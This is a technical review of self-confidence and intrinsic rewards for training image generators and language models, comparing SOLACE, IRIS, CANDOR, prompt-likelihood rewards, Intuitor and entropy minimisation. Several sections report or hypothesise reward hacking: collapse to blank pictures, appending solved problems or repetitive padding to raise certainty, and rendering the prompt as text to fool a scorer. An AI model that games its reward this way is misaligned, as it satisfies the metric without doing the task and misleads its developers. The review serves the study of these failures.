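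$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and read their likelihoods needs more samples as this coefficient grows. In the picture example the coefficient is 100, so 50 samples have a 39% chance of including the plain picture, and 300 have a 95% chance. For long texts, the coefficient can grow exponentially with length.

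The second way is reinforcement learning with a frozen scorer and a KL penalty. Its guarantee also requires a margin, meaning that the most likely answer must be clearly more probable than the runner-up. If an output were only 1% more probable than each of 999 others, giving it half of the probability would take an exponent of about 694, or a $\beta$ of about 0.0014. But reinforcement learning can explore, and for some simple families of models, a method that deliberately seeks out new answers no longer depends on coverage and needs exponentially fewer samples.

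All these guarantees concern reaching the most likely answer, which may not be a good one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is useful. The picture example comfortably meets their conditions, with modest coverage and a tenfold lead, so the theory guarantees that sharpening will find the plain picture.

They tested the assumption by sampling up to 50 answers per question and keeping the one with the highest log-likelihood. Across seven general models and six sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, this method always beat a single random sample and often beat greedy decoding. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones. But accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. In some cases the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative. In others, such as GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the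 method picked short answers that left out the reasoning.

### When sharpening raises quality

Tomihari and Sato replace the assumption with an exact condition. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an output and $\pi_\alpha$ the power distribution with exponent $\alpha$. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(q,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A slightly higher exponent improves average quality only if better outputs tend to have higher likelihood, that is, if the covariance is positive. One experiment used an exponent of 4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with a sampling method that approximates the power distribution without training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 51% to 71%. The same method raised the likelihood of outputs from a network with random weights, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

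The covariance is measured under the sharpened distribution, so it can change sign as the exponent rises. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.0001 to each of 5,000 incoherent texts, 0.001 to each of 490 good texts, and 0.01 to one repetitive text.

| Exponent | Incoherent | Good | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 33% | 67% |
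| 5 | 0.00005% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

At first, sharpening mainly removes incoherent texts, so quality rises. Once few of those are left, it mainly moves probability from the good texts to the repetitive one. The likelihood reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell when quality has started to fall.

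## What happens when image generators are rewarded for their own confidence?

If confidence mostly tracks simplicity, training an image generator on its own confidence should make its pictures plainer. Published results conflict on whether it does. Kim and Cho report that this training makes a generator follow prompts better. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) report that a different type of generator gets worse when rewarded for certainty and better when rewarded for uncertainty. Lee and colleagues retested Kim and Cho's model, found almost no improvement, and proposed a reward that compares the model's errors with and without the prompt.

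### Rewarding accurate denoising

Kim and Cho presented their method, SOLACE, at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and each training step works as follows:

1. The model draws 16 pictures for each prompt. It uses 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, with classifier-free guidance switched on.
2. The algorithm adds fresh noise to each finished picture, still in latent form, at five of the noise levels that the sampler itself uses. Every picture gets the same eight noise draws, which form four pairs of opposites so that they average to zero.
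3. With guidance off, the network predicts the direction from the picture to the noise, $\epsilon-z_0$. Adding the known picture $z_0$ gives the network's estimate of the noise.
4. The algorithm turns the errors into denoising self-confidence scores, standardizes them across the batch at each noise level and averages them over the levels.
5. GRPO updates the model, using this average as the reward.

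The training needs prompts but no example pictures, labels or outside judges. Kim and Cho used prompts describing scenes that contain particular words, such as a lobby sculpture with an inscription. They trained a small set of added weights for 2,000 iterations, which took about 30 hours on eight GPUs.

The reported score on GenEval rose from 0.65 to 0.71. GenEval's prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the pictures for them. On a text-rendering test, which measures how closely the lettering in a picture matches the requested words, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.67. These results nearly match those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has more than three times as many parameters. Scores from models trained on human preferences hardly changed, but 40 participants in a user study favoured the new pictures for both realism and agreement with the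 prompt.

Results on other generators were mixed. For FLUX.1-Dev, the text rendering score rose from 0.61 to 0.65 and GenEval stayed at 0.66. For the older SDXL, GenEval rose from 0.23 to 0.25.

To support the idea that confidence reflects quality, Kim and Cho compared pictures made in 10 steps without guidance, in 10 steps with guidance, and in 20 steps with guidance. Both picture quality and the model's self-confidence rose from each setting to the next. However, GRPO compares pictures made in the same way for the same prompt, and confidence could rise with better sampling settings without being higher for the better pictures in such a group.

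The live model computes the reward. When Kim and Cho used a frozen copy of the original model instead, GenEval reached 0.69 and text rendering stayed at 0.61. They suggest that a live scorer's judgements improve as the model does. But with a live scorer, the pictures and the standard for judging them can drift together.

### The collapse to blank pictures

When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the model easily collapsed and produced blank or textureless pictures, and the KL penalty was not enough to prevent this. These pictures earn a high reward because noise is very easy to identify on a blank picture. Average self-confidence climbed steeply before the pictures degenerated, so a sudden rise in the reward was a warning of failure.

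Their main remedy is to apply the GRPO updates only to the last 60% of the steps, which means six of the nine trainable ones. The early steps settle the layout of a picture, and the later ones fill in detail. When Karczewski and colleagues searched for high-density pictures, they got blank images if the search started early in denoising and only blurred ones if it started late. Updating only the later steps therefore removes the most direct way to reach a blank picture. But the same pictures still earn the highest rewards, and because the same network performs every step, an update for a late step can still alter the early ones.

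Training also collapsed when the model generated images without guidance, and it was sensitive to other settings. Kim and Cho trained FLUX on only the last half of the steps to keep training stable. With 32 images per prompt instead of 16, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ended up below its starting point, at 0.61 on GenEval and 0.51 on text rendering. Its score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, fell from 0.84 to 0.16.

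### Does the improvement hold up?

Lee and colleagues downloaded the model that Kim and Cho had released and scored it alongside the base model, using the same evaluation code and initial noise for both.

| Test | Base, Kim and Cho | SOLACE, Kim and Cho | Base, Lee et al. | SOLACE, Lee et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| Text rendering | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
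| PickScore (preference) | 22.34 | 22.41 | 22.37 | 22.36 |
| HPSv2.1 (preference) | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.276 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The GenEval gain shrinks from 0.06 to 0.005 in Lee and colleagues' evaluation. The test uses 2,212 pictures, so a score near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.01, and a gain of 0.005 is too small to be evidence of improvement. About two thirds of the difference between the two gains comes from the base model, which scores higher in their evaluation. For text rendering, most of the difference comes from the trained model, which scores 0.626 instead of 0.67.

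A difference in scoring rules may have contributed. Kim and Cho describe a counting score that gives partial credit, so a picture of three chairs earns 0.75 when the prompt asks for four. The official evaluator, which Lee and colleagues used, gives it zero. Partial credit usually raises scores, so on its own it can't explain why Kim and Cho's base model scored lower. It could explain part of the gap if they took the base model's score from an earlier paper, as they did for some other baselines, and applied the more generous rule only to their own model. This is a guess, since they say they followed the official procedure.

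The baseline also matters for their largest reported gain. They took a version of the model that other researchers had trained to maximize PickScore, continued its training with SOLACE, and reported that its GenEval score rose from 0.54 to 0.77. Lee and colleagues measured 0.75 before the extra training and 0.72 after it.

Lee and colleagues also trained their own model on self-confidence, using the settings that Kim and Cho report. It performed much worse than the released model. Its GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474 and its text-rendering score from 0.626 to 0.446, and it scored below the base model on every other measure too. Its pictures were also simpler, with the average PNG file shrinking from 334 to 213 kilobytes on the GenEval prompts and from 377 to 203 on the text-rendering prompts.

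It is unclear why two runs with nearly the same settings ended so differently. One small difference is that Kim and Cho describe using the same noise draws for all the pictures in a group, while Lee and colleagues drew new noise for each picture. Another possible explanation is that the method is sensitive to small changes. Kim and Cho's own run with 32 pictures per prompt also damaged the model badly, so the standard settings may be close to the point of collapse, and the released model may come from a run that did not collapse.

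For the released model, Lee and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they measured both models the same way, although they also had a rival method to promote. Kim and Cho's user study is still evidence in SOLACE's favour.

### Why the score barely depends on the prompt

Lee and colleagues found that the base model's self-confidence was closely related to file size but hardly related to correctness, so we would expect the simpler pictures they saw in their run.

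They made those measurements on pictures drawn at a guidance strength of 7, the evaluation setting. At 4.5, the training setting, self-confidence did slightly better, ranking the more correct picture higher in 55% of pairs on one set of prompts and 52% on the other. Its correlation with file size was still −0.72 and −0.65, so the training signal contained a little information about correctness and far more about simplicity.

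Scores computed with and without the prompt rank the pictures almost identically because including the prompt barely changes the denoising error. On a fixed set of the base model's pictures, the average logarithm of the error was −0.9834 without the prompt and −1.0035 with it, a reduction in the error of only about 2%. Differences in background and texture change the error by much more than that.

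### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Chen and colleagues studied Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. They could therefore compute self-certainty directly from Janus-Pro's predictions instead of using denoising error as a proxy.

The IRIS paper trained two models on external rewards and tracked their self-certainty. A language model rewarded for correct mathematical answers became more certain of its text tokens, but Janus-Pro, rewarded with the average of four image judges, became less certain of its image tokens. The paper concluded that an intrinsic reward for images should favour low certainty, and based the IRIS method on this.

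For each prompt, Janus-Pro generates eight short descriptions of a possible picture and draws one picture from each. The reward is the negative of self-certainty, summed over all text and image tokens, and GRPO compares the eight results. In the latest version of the paper, posted in January 2026, Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence from the uniform distribution in the formula. In the caption of the opening figure, they instead call self-certainty a negative cross-entropy, which would make it fall as predictions become more peaked.

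The table shows GenEval scores for the Janus-Pro model with about one billion parameters. The last column is for the same model trained on the four image judges.

| Category | Before training | IRIS | External rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Counting | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Colours | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Position | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
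| Matching colours to objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On GenEval, IRIS did about as well as the external rewards in four categories but made no progress on counting or on matching colours to objects. The 553 GenEval prompts were also used for training, so these scores don't show how well the gains carry over to new prompts. Scores also rose on benchmarks with new prompts. On T2I-CompBench, which tests how well pictures combine objects and attributes, the overall score rose from 0.334 to 0.378, compared with 0.379 with external rewards. On WISE, which tests world knowledge, it rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.38 with external rewards.

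Chen and colleagues also asked 15 people to choose the best of three pictures for each of 100 prompts. They chose the IRIS picture 45% of the time, the picture from the model trained on external rewards 42%, and the original model's picture 13%.

The gains were much smaller for the model with seven billion parameters. GenEval went from 0.76 to 0.77, with a spread of 0.03 across random seeds, and WISE from 0.46 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues write that IRIS outperforms training on individual external rewards. On WISE, this was true for the small model, but the large model scored higher when trained on a judge of how well a picture matches its whole prompt (0.485) than when trained with IRIS (0.471).

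#### Text, pictures and two kinds of gradient

Chen and colleagues also trained versions that changed the reward for text and image tokens separately. They scored the results with the four image judges, which IRIS never uses.

| Text self-certainty | Image self-certainty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lower | lower | steady improvement (IRIS) |
| lower | no reward | little effect |
| no reward | lower | similar at first, then a rapid decline after 200 steps |
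| lower | higher | rapid decline |
| higher | lower | worse than IRIS |

Rewarding certainty on image tokens was clearly harmful and made the pictures more uniform. Lowering image certainty helped, but the improvement lasted only when the text reward also encouraged varied descriptions. These descriptions became longer and more vivid during training. For example, a description of a computer keyboard grew from a few words about a black and white keyboard to a paragraph covering the keys, the screen and the background. Training without any descriptions gave worse results, so part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to write more detailed prompts for itself.

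The choice of optimization method mattered even more. Self-certainty is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so a developer could lower it with ordinary gradient descent instead of reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the model produced meaningless pictures after a few hundred steps.

The two methods follow different parts of the same gradient. If $r_\theta(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and depends on the model's own parameters $\theta$, then

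$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]$$

GRPO estimates the term with $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. Ordinary gradient descent on sampled outputs follows only the other term, which changes the parameters so that the same outputs earn a higher reward. For IRIS, this second term flattens the predictions until every token is equally likely, and the model then produces static.

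Chen and colleagues describe GRPO as an implicit form of regularization because it selects among pictures that the model already produces. That explains why the pictures stay sensible for a while during training. But static would still earn the highest possible reward, so GRPO may only slow the model's drift toward static. They stopped training after 800 steps, so their results do not show what happens in much longer runs.

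### Why reversing the sign is not a correction

A reward for uncertainty reverses the bias of a reward for confidence, favouring detail whether or not the prompt asked for it. Lee and colleagues make this point about denoising self-confidence, and their measurements show that changing its sign would achieve little. Self-confidence ranks the more correct picture higher in 48% of pairs on the GenEval prompts and 51% on the text-rendering prompts, so its negative does so in 52% and 49%. File size alone does so in 53% and 50%, which means that rewarding low confidence in Stable Diffusion would favour correct pictures about as often as rewarding large files.

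IRIS can still improve a model whose pictures start out too simple. The small Janus-Pro fairly often left out one of two requested objects, and pushing it towards fuller pictures would help with that. It would not help the model draw exactly three objects or give each object the right colour, and IRIS made no progress on either. The much smaller gains for the larger model also fit this explanation. The comparison is indirect, because self-certainty over image tokens is a different score from denoising error, and nobody has reported how self-certainty correlates with correctness among Janus-Pro's pictures for the same prompt.

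A developer could stop at a level of complexity somewhere between blank pictures and static, but the right level depends on the model and the prompt. A picture of a street market should be more complex than a picture of a plain white cup, for example. A score that only measures complexity doesn't measure whether a picture is as complex as its prompt requires.

### Comparing errors with and without the prompt

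Lee and colleagues therefore use the prompt to separate the two sources of confidence. A blank wall makes noise easy to identify whether or not the network knows the prompt. A well-drawn guitar should be easier to denoise when the network knows that the prompt asked for a guitar. Their reward, CANDOR, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors:

$$D=\log \mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log\mathrm{MSE}(c)$$

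Here $c$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The network receives the same noisy picture in both cases. Models that use classifier-free guidance can already make predictions for an empty prompt, so the method needs no second model.

Suppose the complexity of a picture multiplies both errors by the same factor $a$, so that the errors are $a\,u$ without the prompt and $a\,v$ with it. Then

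$$D=\log(a\,u)-\log(a\,v)=\log u-\log v$$

and the factor disappears. Two invented pictures show the effect:

| Picture | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Self-confidence | Log-ratio $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, blank wall | 0.200 | 0.199 | 1.61 | 0.005 |
| Right object, full bookshelf | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.72 | 0.030 |

Self-confidence strongly favours the wrong object because the wall is easy to denoise. The log-ratio favours the right object because the prompt reduces the error by 3% for that object, compared with only 0.5% for the wrong one.

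Subtracting the errors without taking logarithms would favour complex pictures, as subtracting a compressed size can. Taking the ratio puts complex pictures at a disadvantage if complexity adds a fixed amount to both errors instead of multiplying them, because the ratio then moves closer to 1. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, the remaining correlation between $D$ and file size was weak, at 0.12 on the GenEval prompts and 0.11 on the text-rendering prompts.

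The score resembles pointwise mutual information, since a lower denoising error corresponds to a higher lower bound on the log-likelihood. But subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the difference, and $D$ uses logarithms of the errors. Lee and colleagues therefore use mutual information to motivate their score but do not claim that the score measures it.

Within groups of pictures for the same prompt, $D$ ranked the more correct picture higher in 60% of pairs on the GenEval prompts and 63% on the text-rendering prompts. Removing the remaining effect of file size did not change these figures. Both are well above chance, but $D$ still ranked the less correct picture higher in about four pairs in ten. Training can work with such a noisy signal because errors in both directions partly cancel over thousands of groups.

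### Training with the log-ratio

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with $D$ as the only reward, keeping the settings from their self-confidence run. The live model computes both errors.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | Average file, GenEval prompts | Average file, text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 kB | 377 kB |
| Self-confidence reward | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 kB | 203 kB |
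| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 kB | 418 kB |

Changing only the reward determined whether training damaged or improved the model. CANDOR also raised HPSv2.1 from 0.283 to 0.297 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. Its pictures were somewhat more complex than the base model's, consistent with the small positive correlation with file size. The scores were similar after 1,040, 1,520 and 2,000 iterations, with no sign of collapse over that period.

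Classifier-free guidance already pushes pictures towards what the prompt makes more probable, so CANDOR might only have taught the model to behave as if guidance were stronger. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran the base model at five guidance strengths. Its best text-rendering score was 0.644, well below CANDOR's 0.704. Its best GenEval score was 0.690, much closer to CANDOR's 0.706, and they describe the two as comparable. The clearest gains are therefore in text rendering, which supplied the training prompts, and in the preference scores.

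They also continued training three models that other researchers had trained on external rewards. PickScore and ImageReward rose for all three. Some other scores fell. For example, GenEval dropped from 0.94 to 0.92 for the model that had been trained on GenEval itself. The text-rendering model's score on its own task stayed at 0.92.

#### Which parts matter

Adding self-confidence back to the log-ratio brought back much of the bias. The combined score correlated with file size at about −0.47 and ranked pairs correctly 57% and 60% of the time, compared with 60% and 63% for the log-ratio alone.

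The reference can also be an unrelated prompt from the same benchmark. Using one instead of an empty prompt gave 62% and 61%. The reference needs to reflect the difficulty of the picture without including the content of the actual prompt.

The log-ratio's accuracy also depended on the noise level. At the lowest level, it was almost useless, putting 52% and 51% of pairs in the right order. Faint noise hides only fine texture, and the prompt gives little information about that. Leaving out the two lowest levels raised the figures to 62% and 65%. Lee and colleagues still kept all the levels in training so that their method would differ from SOLACE only in its reward.

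#### Can the model cheat?

The policy could raise $D$ without drawing better pictures, by becoming worse at denoising without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by giving the base model's pictures to the trained model. The average log error without the prompt had fallen slightly, from −0.9834 to −0.9869, and the error with the prompt was practically unchanged, so the model had not raised $D$ this way in 2,000 iterations. Nothing in the reward rules it out, however, and a longer run or a weaker KL penalty might give a different result.

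The evidence also comes from a single base model and, for the main training result, one random seed. The method only works for generators that can make predictions without a prompt, and each noise draw requires two runs of the network instead of one. The method rewards agreement with the prompt, so a developer who wants a particular visual style would still need another reward.

### Scoring the prompt given the picture

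Another approach is to ask how probable the prompt is once a model has seen the picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, do this with a multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text. They show it the generated picture $y$, feed it the original prompt $x_1,\dots,x_T$ word by word, and record the probability it gives to each next token. The reward, called SpectraReward, is the average log-probability:

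$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,y)$$

The model assigns a probability to each word of the prompt, given the picture, rather than writing a caption or giving a mark. In one example, the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows five, and the drop in probability falls mainly on the word "Two". When a chair replaces a requested guitar, "guitar" becomes much less probable.

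Huang and colleagues point out that GRPO makes it unnecessary to subtract $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the prompt alone, to correct for words that are easy to predict without any picture. All the pictures in a group share the same prompt, so $\log p(x)$ is the same for each of them and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Words such as "a" and "of", which are about equally probable for every picture, cancel in the same way.

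In most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model scores the pictures, so the reward is not intrinsic. But models that can both interpret and generate pictures can score their own work. The team trained one such model, BAGEL, both ways. Its GenEval score rose by 4.3 points (out of 100) with the best external scorer and by 5.5 points when BAGEL scored itself. The external scorers ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and larger ones were not always better. Their explanation is that BAGEL's way of interpreting pictures suits the kind of pictures it generates. The gains appeared on outside tests, so they can't come only from BAGEL agreeing with itself.

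Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, use nearly the same reward, called GvU. It is the geometric mean of the prompt's token probabilities, which equals the exponential of their average log-probability. Exponentiating keeps the pictures in a group in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. They trained X-Omni, another model that both interprets and generates pictures, on 50,000 prompts about the positions, numbers and details of objects. Its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Counting improved from 0.60 to 0.74, and matching attributes to objects improved from 0.26 to 0.58. IRIS failed to improve these two skills in Janus-Pro, but the models and training prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

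Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea in both directions in a method called dual self-rewards. When the model generates several pictures for a prompt, each picture's reward is the likelihood of the prompt given that picture. When it generates several descriptions of a picture, each description's reward is the likelihood of the picture given that description. All the descriptions are of the same picture, so its complexity affects their scores alike.

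#### Where complexity can still enter

Bayes' rule connects these rewards to the log-ratio. For a prompt $x$ and a picture $y$,

$$\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

CANDOR uses the right-hand side of the equation, the difference between two large numbers that both depend on every detail of the picture. That difference is around 2% of the error. The prompt-based rewards use the left-hand side, adding up the log-probabilities of a few dozen words without computing the picture's own likelihood.

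Suppose a prompt asks for two cats. A bookshelf behind the cats could add thousands of bits to the picture's code length, which would outweigh a wrong number of cats in a self-likelihood reward. The wrong number can matter more when the reward is the prompt's likelihood given the picture. If the bookshelf lowers the probability of the word "two" from 0.50 to 0.45, it adds only 0.15 bits to the prompt's code length. A picture with five cats might lower that probability to 0.05, which adds 3.3 bits.

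A picture's complexity can still affect the reward indirectly. A crowded picture contains more things that a description might mention, so the scorer may give a short prompt a lower probability even if the picture satisfies it. The reward could then favour pictures that contain the requested objects and little else. With long, detailed prompts, the reward could instead favour more complex pictures, because a picture needs many details to make all the words probable.

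The reward also depends on whether the scorer interprets pictures sensibly. A picture with the prompt written across it in large letters would make every word of the prompt easy for the scorer to predict. A generator that can render text might learn this shortcut during long training, and checking for plain pictures or large files would not detect it.

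## When does self-certainty help a language model, and how does it fail?

Language models trained on their own certainty usually improve at first, most clearly on mathematics problems. If training continues, most of them get worse, and some end up worse than they were before training.

### Gains without an answer key

Zhao and colleagues call their self-certainty training Intuitor. They ran it on 7,500 competition mathematics problems without using the answers.

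The table compares Intuitor with ordinary training on correct answers for two models without instruction tuning. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH500 contains harder competition problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answer to an open-ended request above a reference answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
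|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| | correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| | self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| | correct answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| | self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 12.8 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well on mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and it also helped models outside the Qwen family. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score rose from 43.6% to 47.6% and OLMo-2-7B's from 30.2% to 37.2%.

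Better mathematics explains only part of the gain. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Qwen3-14B rose from 48.0% to 86.4% on GSM8K. It had already scored 79.4% on the harder MATH500 problems before training, so presumably it could do the school arithmetic and was losing marks for some other reason.

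In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasoning from formatting. They compared their reward, negative token entropy, with one that only checks whether the answer is in the required format. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions for American high-school students, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

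| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| negative entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Across six models and five benchmarks, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, so formatting can't account for the whole gain. But random rewards did as well as the format reward, and on average they produced about a third of the entropy reward's improvement. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers. Those scores therefore measure how well a model can adapt to a known set of problems, which is easier than improving in general.

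Agarwal and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposed the same entropy reward at about the same time, along with a reward based on the log-probability of the sampled answer. Other researchers have since trained with both rewards for longer and found that the early gains do not last.

### Why training settles on the majority answer

He and colleagues prove their main theorem for majority voting, a related reward that ignores token probabilities. The model answers a problem several times. Responses with the most common final answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

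With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. If the majority result has total probability $p$, one full round of training changes it to

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the model gets the result 12 in 40% of its responses, with the rest spread over other results. The probability of 12 rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. If 12 is right, accuracy climbs from 40% towards 100%. If the right result is 15, accuracy falls from 30% towards zero.

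Under the theorem, the model ends up giving only the majority result if that result keeps its majority and every update makes it more probable. Each update must also cover a reasonable share of the distance to the optimum, because otherwise the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below 1. The responses that reach the majority result keep their relative proportions, so in theory majority voting favours that result without favouring short or repetitive ways of reaching it.

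The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers in three competition tests. The model's answers then became more and more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five different rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

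### How the formula shapes the failure

The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | slow decline |
| Sequence probability | very short answers |
| Mean token log-probability | repetition |
| Negative token entropy | repetition |

Using sequence probability as the reward favors short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, cutting an answer from 50 tokens to 20 makes the reward about 24 times as large.

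Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards the model for adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.05 nats each, the average falls to 0.16, although the solution is unchanged. The same repetition loop appears when a decoder always picks the most probable token, but here training reinforces it.

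In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with negative entropy, and after a few updates it produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. That model was already prone to repetition before the training. With the stronger Qwen2.5-3B, the models trained with entropy and self-certainty reached similar peak accuracy, but over two passes through the data the entropy-trained model declined steadily while the self-certainty-trained model stayed near its peak.

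Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding can raise it too. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the base model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to each answer. Its answers suddenly became longer, and its accuracy collapsed.

The same setup stayed stable when the live model was the scorer, and they conclude that live scoring prevents this kind of exploitation. Their results with larger models suggest that this protection is limited. Under the original settings, the 7B model often solved the assigned problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and it did so more often as training continued. To stop this, they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample 16 answers per problem.

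### Training on one problem at a time

To see what training changes, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 epochs, using the mean token log-probability as the reward. They then checked whether each copy's greedy answer was correct.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two runs changed a wrong answer into a right one, and one did the reverse. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that fixed a wrong answer, that sample was usually correct, so the model could already produce the right answer even though greedy decoding didn't.

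Training on one problem can also affect a model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, then tested it on two problems left out of that training. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. This is limited evidence, because the earlier runs had fixed the same two problems. Both were already close to being solved, so a general increase in decisiveness may have been enough to fix them.

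### Better formatting, then fewer second thoughts

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen base models on mathematics with self-certainty and with both of Agarwal and colleagues' rewards, with the log-probability divided by length. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting point.

They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the MATH500 problems by whether the result was right and whether it was in the required format.

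| Training steps | Right result, right format | Right result, wrong format | All right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the same row's count of wrong answers.) In the first 20 steps, the score that counts only correctly formatted answers rose by 28 while the number of right answers fell by two, so this model's entire early gain came from formatting. By step 40, it solved 30 fewer problems than before training.

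Zhang and colleagues link the decline to a drop in transition words such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words tend to appear where a model is uncertain how to continue, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Between the start of training and step 80, their frequency in the answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. In their account, the model starts out underconfident and keeps generating text after it should have answered. Training first corrects this, but further training makes the model settle on its first idea. Qwen2.5-Math, whose earlier training included a large amount of mathematics, kept improving throughout.

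#### Does initial entropy decide who benefits?

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on self-certainty helps most when a model's initial entropy is high. They tested this by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then training each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with at most 15% of the tuned model had initial entropies of 0.489 or more and improved. A mixture with 20%, at 0.436, and the tuned model itself, at 0.377, showed little or no improvement.

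He et al. dispute that entropy is the deciding factor. In their runs, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. A base Llama model failed by step 40, while its fine-tuned version improved before collapsing. Prabhudesai et al. also improved models that were already instruction-tuned, though mostly by training on the test problems.

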